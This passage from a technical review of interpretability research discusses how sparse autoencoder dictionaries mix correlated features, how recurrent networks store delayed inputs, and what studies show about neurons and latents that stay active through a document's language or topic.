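Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest data had five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Each feature was on in 40% of samples, which makes two active features on average. One feature, A, had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK dictionary with a budget of 2 recovered all five features. For a budget of 1.8, they started the dictionary at the correct answer, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of A's direction. With a correlation of −0.4 the component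 was negative, and with no correlation there was none. The mixing grew as the budget fell from 2.0 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

A small case from the proof shows why training leads to incorrect directions. Two features each have strength 1 when on, and the dictionary may use only one latent per sample. The first feature is on alone in 40% of samples, and both are on in another 40%. A dictionary with the correct directions misses the second feature whenever both are on, so its average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead points along 0.6 of the first feature plus 0.4 of the second, the average error falls to about 0.15. The error increases when the first feature is on alone, but it decreases by more when both are on.

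For a dictionary without biases, the proof predicts positive mixing whenever more features are active than the budget allows, even if the features are uncorrelated. The experiments showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at a correlation of −0.4. The decoder's bias probably explains the difference. It can supply an omitted feature's average strength at every sample, so the latents absorb only the part that varies with the other features.

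A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were on in an average sample. A dictionary trained with a budget of 11 recovered them all. With a budget of 18, many latents were still correct, but with a budget of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At a budget of 5, the trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary given the true directions. Better reconstruction at a fixed budget therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the right features. Raising the budget from 2 to 11 during training didn't fix the latents, but starting at 20 and lowering it worked.

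The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of the topic feature and its technical word. The topic is on for 40% of the tokens where the word feature is on, and for 0.8% of all tokens. Suppose that both have strength 1 and that a tight budget always excludes the topic latent when the word latent fires. If the word latent fires at a constant strength, its best direction is the word's direction plus 0.4 of the topic's. Latents for other words typical of the topic would pick up similar components, so the topic would appear in the code as brief activity in many word latents, with no single latent staying on. Two such word latents would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14, while the true word features have 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyze dictionaries of this form, in which many latents contain a share of one common feature, and propose the average similarity between latents as a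 warning sign that the budget is wrong.

This outcome depends on which latent the budget excludes. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations, so it would keep a strong topic latent and drop the word latents instead. The topic latent would then absorb only about 0.05 of each dropped word's direction, because each word is active on 5% of the topic's tokens. The toy features are also active fifty times as often as this topic feature, and each toy sample is independent of the one before.

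The toy data don't include crowded documents, which have more active features per token than others. In the earlier example, half of the documents have 20 active features per token and the rest have 80. A TopK budget of 50 matches the average, but it is too large for the first half and too small for the second. BatchTopK can shift part of its budget to the crowded documents.

### Features that a network has to remember

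*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger benchmark for sparse autoencoders, also draws each sample's features independently of the other samples. Its correlation matrix is low-rank, so within each sample a few shared factors turn groups of features on together, much as topics would.

Time does matter in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one input at a time and carry a single hidden state forward. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks to repeat each input after a delay of k steps. The task is the same as in the original toy model when there is no delay, but a delay of three steps requires the network to hold each input while three more arrive.

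The hidden state changes at every step, so a feature's direction depends on how many steps ago the feature entered. In a linear network, an input that enters along the direction w lies along Mˢw after s steps, where M is the matrix that updates the hidden state. Storing one feature for k steps therefore takes k + 1 directions. With five features and a two-dimensional hidden state, the best networks kept all five features at no delay, three at a delay of one, two at a delay of two, and one at delays of three and five. They used 5, 6, 6, 4 and 6 directions respectively, so the number of directions stayed roughly level while the number of features fell. The networks didn't keep a feature for only part of the delay, because a feature that fades before its output is due can't help produce that output.

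Networks with a ReLU could pack these directions tightly. Before a feature was due to be output, its direction pointed away from the direction that produces the output, so the ReLU set its false readings to zero. In a hidden state of ten dimensions, a network held ten features at three ages each, or 30 directions, with almost no interference. Between 8% and 54% of training runs learned such an arrangement, depending on the architecture, the delay and the sparsity.

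The inputs in these experiments are independent from step to step, so the persistence comes from the task and not from the data. Document-level features also require a different kind of memory. To continue a French text, a model must keep track of the language, but not of how many tokens ago it was identified. Sharma and colleagues also tried random delays of up to ten steps, where a feature's exact age matters less. Many features then stayed on one line and only became weaker with age, and one type of network again arranged five features in a pentagon. Sharma and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, but the results suggest that a persistent feature needn't take up a new direction at every token.

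Shi and colleagues' formula for the loss of a linear network also shows where persistent inputs would matter. Two of its terms depend on the probability that a feature is on at two different times. This probability is p² for independent inputs, and they note that correlated sequences would add covariance terms. For the document-level feature with a density of 0.8%, the probability for two tokens in the same document is 0.01 × 0.8², or 0.64%, compared with 0.0064% under independence. Both terms become a hundred times larger, so they are no longer negligible for rare features.

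One of these terms penalizes false readings that add up across ages. The other lowers the loss when the network reads the feature at the wrong age, because a feature that was on five steps ago was probably also on six steps ago. Interference between a persistent feature's own past values can therefore be constructive, like the interference between words from the same passage.

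## Neurons and latents observed to stay on through a document

Researchers look in trained models for single units, either neurons or dictionary latents, whose activity follows some property of the text. A neuron is one entry of the vector inside a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. Researchers have found units that stay active through long passages, most often those that track the language of the text, but they have rarely measured how long the activity lasts. Most of the evidence is averages over sentences or documents, and a unit that is weakly active throughout can have the same average as one that fires strongly a few times.

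### Context neurons for French, Go and patents

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues searched for such neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from at most k neurons. With k = 1, this method finds the single neuron that best predicts the property.

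They expected properties such as "is French" to have their own neurons. Such a property helps predict nearly every token in a document, so keeping it free of interference could justify using a whole neuron. Several such properties can also apply at once, which makes them harder to store in superposition than word pairs, since only one pair can end at a given position.

Their labels described whole sequences: the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of GitHub files, and the source of documents in the Pile, Pythia's training data. They averaged each neuron's activation over a sequence and trained the classifier on the averages. Since an average can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, they then recorded activations at every token. They describe in detail three neurons that were active almost exclusively in French, Go code and US patents,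 respectively, and show 21 more examples.

One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" only in Go code. Many other programming languages use the same token as a keyword, so the difference in activity must come from the surrounding text.

To test whether the models used these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues set one neuron at a time to zero at every token. The prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose in the neuron's context and hardly changed elsewhere. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the rise was 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons that carry the same information, so the small effect doesn't mean it relies less on information about the language.

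The neurons' activity didn't match their contexts exactly. Many code neurons stopped firing inside comments, where programmers write ordinary prose. A comment is a block of tokens, so it interrupts a code neuron's activity once rather than at random points. The French neuron also fired outside French text, on French names and on words strongly associated with France, which would inflate a count of the documents in which it is active.

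### A German neuron and the phrases that depend on it

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a German neuron in the smallest Pythia model. They collected 10,000 activation values from German parliamentary text and 10,000 from English, and fitted a threshold that separated the two with an F1 score of 0.97. F1 combines precision (the share of above-threshold values that come from German) with recall (the share of German values that are above the threshold). If both were 0.97, the neuron would be below its threshold for 3% of the German values. The score does not show whether those values come from isolated tokens or longer stretches of text.

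The neuron was ablated by fixing it at its average value on English text. This removes the information about language but keeps any constant contribution that later layers rely on. The ablation raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

They then split this effect into a direct part, which reaches the prediction without passing through later layers, and an indirect part, which passes through them. They measured the direct effect by ablating the neuron while holding the later layers at their original activity, and found that it made common German tokens more likely. The indirect effect works through neurons in later layers that recognise particular German token sequences and predict how they continue, but only while the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues collected 189 three-token sequences that depended strongly on the neuron in this way. Ablating the neuron more than doubled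 the model's loss on them.

Here many briefly active units depend on one that stays active. Quirke and colleagues suggest that this reduces interference. There are many three-token sequences and each is rare, so a model probably stores them in superposition, where unrelated text can partly activate them. If the German neuron must also be active, English text can no longer activate them.

The course of training fits this explanation only partly. The model learned the sequences early, at about the same time as the German neuron, and at first predicted them without using the neuron. Its dependence on the neuron then grew for the rest of training, while its predictions of the sequences improved only slightly. Quirke and colleagues do not establish why the dependence developed.

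They also found that 229 neurons could distinguish German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. A neuron can therefore track a text's language closely without the model depending on that neuron.

### Latents for scripts, DNA and encoded data

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, no single neuron represented Arabic. The neuron closest to their Arabic latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the dictionary separated Arabic script from that mixture.

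Bricken and colleagues wrote automatic tests based on the characters in the text to measure how well latents covered their contexts. The Arabic latent's activity correlated with the test for Arabic script at 0.74 over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.55 for a Hebrew latent and 0.8 for one that responded to DNA sequences.

The Arabic latent had regular gaps. It did not fire on the prefix "al-" ("the"), and when the tokenizer split a character into two tokens, it usually fired only on the second. Other Arabic latents fired in these gaps. The model therefore still represented the script when its main latent was inactive, so that latent's runs alone would understate how long the representation persists.

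The DNA latent's activity was closer to continuous. It sometimes missed the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it was the only latent active. In the examples shown, most mismatches between the latent and the test were errors in the test, such as rejecting sequences that contained spaces.

Whether a latent stays on through a text can depend on the dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, the only latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the same model, one latent fired mainly on the letters, another on the digits, and a third on strings that encoded readable text.

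Bricken and colleagues also held the Arabic latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and the model switched to Arabic script. But the latent responded to Farsi and Urdu too, which use the same script, so it doesn't represent the Arabic language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes the more general argument in its title. However, script can't explain every language latent, because some distinguish French from Spanish, which share an alphabet.

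### Language-specific latents in larger models

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such latents in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used translations of the same sentences into ten languages, so the topics didn't differ between languages. For each latent s and language L, they computed

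$$\nu_s^L = \text{mean activation of } s \text{ in } L - \text{average of its means in the other languages},$$

and ranked the latents by this score. In most languages the top latent was far ahead of the rest.

A latent with a high score might still respond only to individual Spanish words. To test this, Deng and colleagues generated sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish latent more strongly after a Spanish beginning than on its own, though less strongly than a Spanish noun did. The latent for the noun's own language activated less strongly. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The test used only five sentences per language, but it shows directly that the latents respond to earlier text as well as to the current word.

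Deng and colleagues ablated a latent by subtracting the part of the hidden state along its direction. Ablating the top two latents for a language raised the loss far more on that language than on others. This method also removes what other features contribute along the same direction, so it is less precise than switching off the latent, but the small changes in loss on other languages suggest that it removed little else.

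In some layers, removing both of the two French latents raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects, while for Spanish and Japanese the effects roughly added up. The second French latent was also among the top two Spanish latents in six layers, so it wasn't specific to French.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, came closer to selecting for persistence. They required a latent to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples of one language, and to be active less than half as often in any other language. Of about two million latents for Llama 3.2 1B, 540 met these criteria, mostly from the middle and late layers.

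Even this rule doesn't require continuous activity. The examples average about 40 tokens, and a latent that fired at random on 10% of tokens would fire at least once in 98.5% of examples that long, so some of the selected latents probably have many gaps. Andrylie and colleagues also traced one English sentence through the model. The latents active in the earliest layers responded to function words such as "has" and "the", while some in the last layer were active across almost the whole sentence.

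Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (*LangFIR*, 2026) started with latents that were active in all 100 sentences sampled from a language. Nearly all of these also fired in all 100 sequences of random tokens, so they probably responded to things like punctuation and white space. Removing them left fewer than five latents per language in Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest latent for each language was close to zero in the other languages they tested, and ablating the top two raised the loss only in the target language, especially in later layers.

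| Study | What a latent must do to qualify | Least activity that could qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Have one of the largest differences in mean activation | No fixed minimum, so a few strongly active tokens could be enough |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Be active on over 10% of tokens and in 98% of examples | About 4 tokens in an example of 40 |
| Wong and colleagues | Be active in all 100 sentences but not in all 100 random sequences | One token per sentence |

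English was an exception. Wong and colleagues found fewer latents for it than for other languages, and ablating those latents had almost no effect. They suggest that the model mixes information about English with general concepts because English dominates its training data. If so, a model may be least likely to have a clear latent for the language it was trained on most.

Steering gives further evidence that models use language latents. Andrylie and colleagues let Llama 3.2 1B write without a prompt while adding the directions of many latents for one language together, at every token and in several layers. The model wrote in the chosen language more often, though stronger steering also produced more incoherent text. When it wrote code, it used the chosen language for comments and quoted text but kept English for the programming syntax. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers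 via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) applied such interventions to one layer at a time and succeeded most often in the middle to late layers.

Deng and colleagues instead used the latents to decide where to apply a steering vector. They computed the vector from the difference between the average hidden states in two languages, and added it only at tokens where one of the top latents for the original language was active. In most cases this changed the language of the continuation more reliably than adding the vector at every token, and did less damage to other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the success rate rose from 92.1% to 95.8% for Spanish but fell from 84.7% to 71.9% for Chinese. The comparison isn't quite even, because the selective method acted on three layers and the other method on one. Still, the selective method could hardly have worked if the latents had fired on only a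 few tokens.

### Units for genre and topic

The evidence for genre and topic is weaker. Apart from the patent neuron, the clearest genre units are two English latents that Andrylie and colleagues found in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B. One responded to conversation and storytelling, including filler words and idioms, and the other to formal or factual writing. A language model generated these descriptions from examples of the latents' activity. Using such descriptions, another language model predicted whether a latent was active in new examples with a median accuracy of about 75% across all the selected latents, compared with 50% for guessing.

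Gurnee and colleagues found topic neurons while searching for neurons that respond to the names of particular types of athlete. Several of the neurons they found turned out to respond to words about the sport in general, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. They discovered this by averaging each neuron's activation separately for every word in the vocabulary. The averages show that the neurons respond to a range of sports words, but not whether they stay active between those words in a match report.

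Some latents found in the work on languages also seem to represent topics. Among the latents selected for Korean, some responded to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and one selected for Thai responded to the word "Thailand". But every selected latent is active on more than a tenth of its language's tokens, and these subjects probably account for far fewer. The descriptions probably fit only the strongest activations.

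### Latents whose topic depends on the document

Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues describe a different sort of topic unit in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied latents of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of all tokens. In the middle layers, some of these fire on long unbroken stretches of text. The topic that such a latent marks seems to change from one document to the next, and the researchers call these latents context-binding.

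Frequent latents produce some long runs by chance, so they compared the average run with its expected length if each token were independent. For a latent with density p, the expected length is 1/(1 − p), or about 1.4 tokens at a density of 30%. The ratio of the actual to the expected length, N, translates directly into the persistence of on/off activity at a lag of one token:

$$R(1) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

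Runs five times as long as expected therefore correspond to a persistence of 0.8, the value for the document-level feature in the earlier example.

Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair describes a position along one line. Activity often switches between the two latents in a pair when the subject of the text changes. In one text, the first latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference.

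Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe one of these latents from five examples at a time. The descriptions were specific when the examples came from a single document, such as references to a series of novels or mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, and vague when they came from different documents, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". This comparison alone is weak evidence, because passages from one document share a subject regardless of which latent selects them.

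A steering experiment by Sun and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active for at least five tokens in a row. The model then continued the text once without steering, once steered towards the first latent, and once steered towards the second. To steer, they removed the pair's contribution from the hidden state and added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had reached in that text. A second language model labelled each continuation as closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

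They counted how often steering changed the verdict, and classed a pair as context-binding if more than 75% of the changes were in the intended direction. If steering had no real effect, the figure would be about 50%. One pair in layer 13 reached 81.5%, and one in layer 12 reached 76.5%. For the highest-scoring pairs, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80% when the judge compared the same continuations with phrases from other documents.

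Sun and colleagues propose that the model uses such a direction as a register that keeps track of which subject is current. The meaning of "on" would then be set separately in each document. Alternatively, the direction could have a fixed but abstract meaning that is hard to put into words, such as a distinction between background information and current events. Steering towards background would then bring back facts about the casino in the casino text and something else in another text, so the results would look much the same under either explanation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

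In both interpretations, these latents stay active through sections of a text but fire too often across the corpus to count as document-level features. Both interpretations also suggest that a document's topic need not have its own latent, because a frequently used direction may carry part of the information.

Sun and colleagues tested whether frequent latents merely result from how dictionaries are trained. They removed the space spanned by all such latents from the hidden states and trained a new dictionary, which had almost no frequent latents. They ran this test at layer 25, but the context-binding pairs they report are in layers 12 to 17.

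### Selected units and selected examples

The researchers in all of these studies chose which units to report. Bricken and colleagues picked latents whose contexts were easy to test automatically and called them cherry-picked. Quirke and colleagues chose token sequences because they depended on the German neuron, so the doubled loss doesn't apply to German sequences in general. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequent latents they examined.

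Good classification scores can also make a unit look more specific than it is. The test of the German neuron used equal amounts of German and English. If the neuron exceeded its threshold on 97% of German tokens and 3% of all others, and German made up 1% of a corpus, only about a quarter of the tokens above the threshold would be German. Gurnee and colleagues found this problem in a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were section headings.

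Researchers often examine a unit by reading the passages in which it is most active, which can hide its other meanings. For one neuron that responded to many unrelated word sequences, 16 of the 20 strongest examples in a large corpus were fragments of German words with the same beginning. The method also hides gaps in a latent's activity, because passages in which a French latent hardly fires never reach the top of its list, even if they are entirely in French. Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which helps reveal other meanings. To find gaps, researchers have to choose documents by language or topic instead of by the latent's activity, and include the tokens on which the latent is off.

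Bricken and colleagues tested what kinds of latent the text alone can produce. They shuffled their model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Most of the latents they could interpret responded to single tokens, but some fired on parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, without following any clear rule.

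## Measurements of how much hidden states carry over from token to token

Statistics computed over whole documents cover every token, so they avoid the problem of hand-picked units. But when a document repeats words, its hidden states will resemble each other even in a model that represents only the current word. It therefore helps to know how much repetition text contains before measuring how much a model carries over.

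### Repetition in the text

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured how far one occurrence of a word raises the chance of another in the same document. He split Associated Press news stories into halves and, for each word, counted the stories that had it in both halves (a) and in the first half only (b). The chance of finding the word in the second half, given that it occurred in the first, is then

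$$P(\text{second half} \mid \text{first half}) \approx \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

In the stories from 1990, "hostages" occurred in both halves of 638 stories and in only the first half of 505, so 56% of stories with the word in the first half also had it in the second. The word occurred in the second half of 1.5% of all stories, and of 0.7% of stories without it in the first half.

Church's other estimate doesn't depend on where he split the story. It divides the number of documents that contain a word at least twice by the number that contain it at least once:

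$$P(\text{two or more} \mid \text{one or more}) \approx \frac{df_2}{df_1}.$$

The two estimates usually agreed to well within a factor of two. "Noriega", the name of Panama's former ruler, had a chance p of about 0.6% of occurring. If mentions were independent, the chance of two mentions would be p², or 0.0036%. Church estimated it at about 0.75p, which is 125 times as high.

The persistence formula from earlier also works for stories split in half. It compares a word's chance of appearing in the second half, given that it appears in the first, with the word's overall chance. The last column below shows the results for Church's figures for 1990.

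| Word | Share of second halves with the word | Share when the first half has it | Persistence between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.8% | 71% | 0.71 |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 0.55 |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 0.26 |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 0.12 |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 0.03 |

"Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common, but "Kennedy" was far more likely to appear again in a document once it had been mentioned. Across the vocabulary, the chance of a second mention hardly depended on how common the word was. A word's rarity is therefore separate from how much it clusters in documents, and the same is true of features.

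These values would be much lower from one token to the next. For example, suppose a word makes up a random 1% of the tokens in 1% of documents and never occurs elsewhere. Its persistence between halves of 500 tokens is 0.99, because nearly every half of those documents contains it, but its persistence between neighbouring tokens is 0.01. Repeated words alone therefore produce brief, scattered resemblances between hidden states and don't explain a signal that stays high between the repetitions.

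Church also found that a story's subject raises the chance of words the story hasn't used yet. He used the first half of each story as a search query and collected the words in the best-matching stories. In 1991, "peace" appeared in 50% of second halves when the first half contained it, 6.2% when only the matching stories did, and 0.9% when neither did.

Genre, as well as subject, affects which words a document repeats. It largely explains why, in the Brown Corpus of 500 documents from several genres, many news and fiction texts contained "said" more than 15 times while many scholarly texts hardly used it.

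### Slow and fast change in BERT

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, separated slow from fast change in the hidden states of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. They treated each of the 768 entries of the hidden state as a neuron and followed its value x_n over an input of N tokens. A discrete cosine transform rewrites such a series as a sum of N waves. The weight of wave k is

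$$F_k = x_0\cos\frac{\pi k}{2N} + x_1\cos\frac{3\pi k}{2N} + \cdots + x_{N-1}\cos\frac{(2N-1)\pi k}{2N}.$$

Wave 0 is constant and represents the neuron's average over the input. The others rise and fall, faster as k increases. To filter a neuron, Tamkin and colleagues set the weights of unwanted waves to zero and reversed the transform. Removing the fast waves smooths the neuron's activity across tokens, while removing the slow ones leaves only the differences in its activity between nearby tokens.

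They divided the waves into five bands and trained a simple classifier on the filtered hidden states for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict a token's part of speech, the function of the utterance around it (such as an apology or a hedge), and the topic of its document. The topic labels were the names of 20 internet discussion groups.

| Band | Waves | Tokens per cycle, for N = 512 | Task for which this band was best |
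|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024, or constant | Topic |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | None |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Function of the utterance |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | None |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Part of speech |

(The cycle lengths follow from the formula, which gives 2N/k tokens. Tamkin and colleagues list lengths about a quarter as long.)

For topics, the classifier was substantially more accurate with the low band than with the unfiltered hidden states, so fast changes were reducing its accuracy. For utterances, the middle band worked about as well as the unfiltered states. For parts of speech, even the best band did worse than no filter, perhaps because lists of nouns or numbers run over several tokens. The filters affected the prediction of masked words, the task BERT was trained on, much as they affected part-of-speech labeling, which suggests that predicting masked words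 depends mostly on nearby text.

Tamkin and colleagues then restricted each fifth of the neurons to its own band and trained BERT further. The restricted model's accuracy on topics was 51.0%, compared with 32.2% for a BERT given the same extra training without the restriction. Its accuracy was also higher on utterances (54.0% versus 47.1%) but lower on parts of speech (94.4% versus 95.9%).

The success of the low band shows that a document's topic is easy to read from the average hidden state, but not that any neuron is steadily active. The low band keeps only the average and one wave that completes half a cycle over the input, so every token gets nearly the same vector. A neuron with value 1 at all 500 tokens has the same average as a neuron with value 100 at five of them and 0 at the rest. Averaging the hidden states at "orbit" and "shuttle" could reveal that a text is about space even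 if the states between those words contained no information about the subject. BERT also processes the whole input at once, so the hidden state at the first token can reflect the last sentence. In models that process text from left to right, information about the topic has to accumulate as more tokens are processed.

### Hidden states compared with earlier ones

Lubana and colleagues measured how much the whole hidden state carries over from token to token in two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, without splitting it into neurons or latents. As a measure of autocorrelation, they first computed the cosine similarity between the hidden state at one position and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. For a given distance between tokens, the similarity changed noticeably with position in the text.

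For comparison, they made a surrogate by replacing every similarity at a given lag with the average for that lag. This keeps the average amount of carry-over and removes only its dependence on position. The difference between the surrogate and the original similarities therefore shows that the statistics change along a text, whereas a standard sparse autoencoder assumes they stay the same. It does not show whether carry-over is large or small.

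The similarities are also hard to interpret. A token 20 positions back is often in the same sentence or the one before, so similarity at that lag is weak evidence about whole documents. Any component that all hidden states share also raises their cosine similarity. If a constant component makes up 80% of each state's squared length, two otherwise unrelated states have a similarity of about 0.8. When Lubana and colleagues later compared tokens from stories, they subtracted the mean to remove such components.

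Their second measurement was the intrinsic dimension, which, as noted earlier, rose along the text but not in artificial data. They scaled each hidden state to length one and compared M different texts at the same position t:

$$d(t) = \left[\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\big(x_t^{(a)}\cdot x_t^{(b)}\big)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

The formula is one divided by the average squared similarity between two texts. If the hidden states spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k, so the dimension is k. The artificial data came from shuffling the positions within each text, which mixes early and late hidden states.

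Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that hidden states hold more concepts as context builds up. But the formula compares texts with each other, not tokens within a text. Suppose each text has one active feature at every position. If ten different features are active across the texts near the beginning and a hundred later on, the dimension rises from 10 to 100, while the number of active features per token stays at one. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that each hidden state comes to hold more concepts. It could also mean that texts start out alike and diverge as their subjects become clear.

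The third measurement asked how much of a hidden state its predecessors can account for. Lubana and colleagues took the hidden state x_t and found the weighted sum of the previous w hidden states that came closest to it. If c_t is that sum, the share of variance explained is

$$\frac{\sum_d \mathrm{var}(c_{t,d})}{\sum_d \mathrm{var}(x_{t,d})},$$

where d runs over the entries of the vector and each variance is taken across texts at the same position. With 500 earlier tokens, the share reached up to 80%.

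Part of this result would occur even with 500 random vectors, because their weighted sums cover a 500-dimensional part of the space. Hidden states in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would capture 500/2,304, or about 22%, of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline beside their result but give no number for it.

A fair baseline would probably be higher than 22%, because hidden states vary more in some directions than in others. If half of their variance lay in 100 directions and the rest were spread evenly, 500 hidden states from unrelated documents would capture about half of the total. The carry-over specific to a document is the variance its own earlier tokens explain beyond what tokens from unrelated documents do.

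The method also fits its weights to the hidden state it is reconstructing, so the 80% does not measure how well earlier hidden states predict a later one. When Lubana and colleagues trained an attention network to reconstruct hidden states from earlier ones, it explained 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the kind of text. That network had to learn one rule for all texts, but it could still use the current hidden state to select which earlier ones to combine.

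The measure also doesn't distinguish a persistent subject from a repeated word. After 500 tokens, a text has already used "the", "of" and most of its key terms. The hidden state at the next "the" will partly resemble the state at an earlier one, which can improve the weighted sum's fit. A component that depends only on position doesn't inflate the result, though, because the variance is taken across texts at one position.

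### What remains after a latent fires

Luo and colleagues measured carry-over for separate directions, using dictionaries trained without information about token order. They trained two kinds, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (a design in which a small dictionary is nested inside a larger one), on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. For latent j, they projected each hidden state onto the latent's direction d_j:

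$$p_j^{(t)} = d_j\cdot x_t .$$

The persistence R_j(τ) is the formula given earlier with this projection as the level.

The measurements covered lags from 1 to 512 tokens, in documents cut to at most 1,024 tokens. A latent had to fire at least 256 times, and for each lag, at least 64 of those firings had to have enough text after them. Latents whose projection hardly rose when they fired were also excluded, because the formula would then divide by a number close to zero.

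In natural documents, the median persistence was clearly above zero at 512 tokens. In the shuffled control, which splices sentences from different documents, it fell to about zero well before that. Luo and colleagues fitted a power law, τ^(−β), to the curves and found an exponent β of about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled text.

If the fits held exactly, each time the lag doubled, persistence would fall to 80% of its previous value in natural text and to 53% to 55% in shuffled text. Between lags of 1 and 512 tokens, it would fall to 14% of its initial value in natural text and to less than 0.5% in shuffled text.

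The median latent's persistence keeps falling as the lag grows, unlike that of an ideal document-level feature. The example feature from earlier has a persistence of 0.80 at every lag until the document ends. The gradual fall could come from a direction that reflects several properties at once, some lasting for a phrase and others for a section or a whole text. Topics also drift within documents, which could contribute to the fall.

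The shuffled control accounts for both position and continuity within sentences. If the projection onto some direction rose towards the end of every text, it would look persistent at long lags, but it should also look persistent in spliced text.

The control doesn't separate topic from the other properties that sentences in a document share. The sentences come from the Pile, which combines academic papers, web pages, books, code and online discussions, so splicing them at random mixes formats, styles and genres as well as topics. A control that joined sentences from different papers in the same field, or from different novels by one author, would change fewer things at a time. Spliced text is also incoherent, and some of the gap between the curves could come from the model stopping its use of context that doesn't help.

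### When the projection misleads

As with the "Beatles" direction, the projection onto a direction can stay high because other active features overlap with that direction. Suppose a word feature's direction overlaps by 0.3 with the direction of its topic. Both features have strength 1, and the topic is active on 80% of the tokens in documents where the word occurs. When the word feature is active, the average projection is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 1.24. On the document's other tokens it is 0.24, even if the word never appears again. Since the overall average is close to zero, the word feature has a persistence of about 0.19 at every lag.

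If language models arrange related words as the bag-of-words networks did, many latents for single words could show persistence that comes from their topic. Applying the formula to whether the latent fires would help distinguish these latents from ones that themselves stay active. In the example, persistence measured this way would be about zero.

Measuring only the latent's activity can cause the opposite error, making a steady feature look brief. The Arabic latent, for example, had gaps in its activity even though the script had not changed. The projection can detect a direction that is too weak to make the latent fire. A high projection with few firings could therefore mean either that the feature is steady but the latent often fails to fire for it, or that the feature is brief and overlaps with a steady one.

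### Whether past activations improve the reconstruction

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a dictionary's earlier activations contain something that its current reconstruction lacks. They took the reconstruction at token t and added a share of each latent's activation from τ tokens before:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{new}} = \hat{x}_t + \sum_j w_{\tau,j}\, f_{t-\tau,j}\, d_j .$$

The weight w_{τ,j} is a single number for each pair of latent and lag. The weights were fitted on 200 documents, and 100 others were used to measure how much of the remaining reconstruction error this "context correction" removed.

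| Model and dictionary | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% at lag 32 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% at lag 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B, both | about 0.40% | about 0.02% at lag 16 |

These are percentages of the variance that the dictionaries leave unexplained. The BatchTopK dictionary for Pythia leaves about 7% unexplained, so the correction at lag 1 recovers about 0.06% of the total variance. The dictionary for Gemma leaves about 27% unexplained, and the correction recovers about 0.11% of the total.

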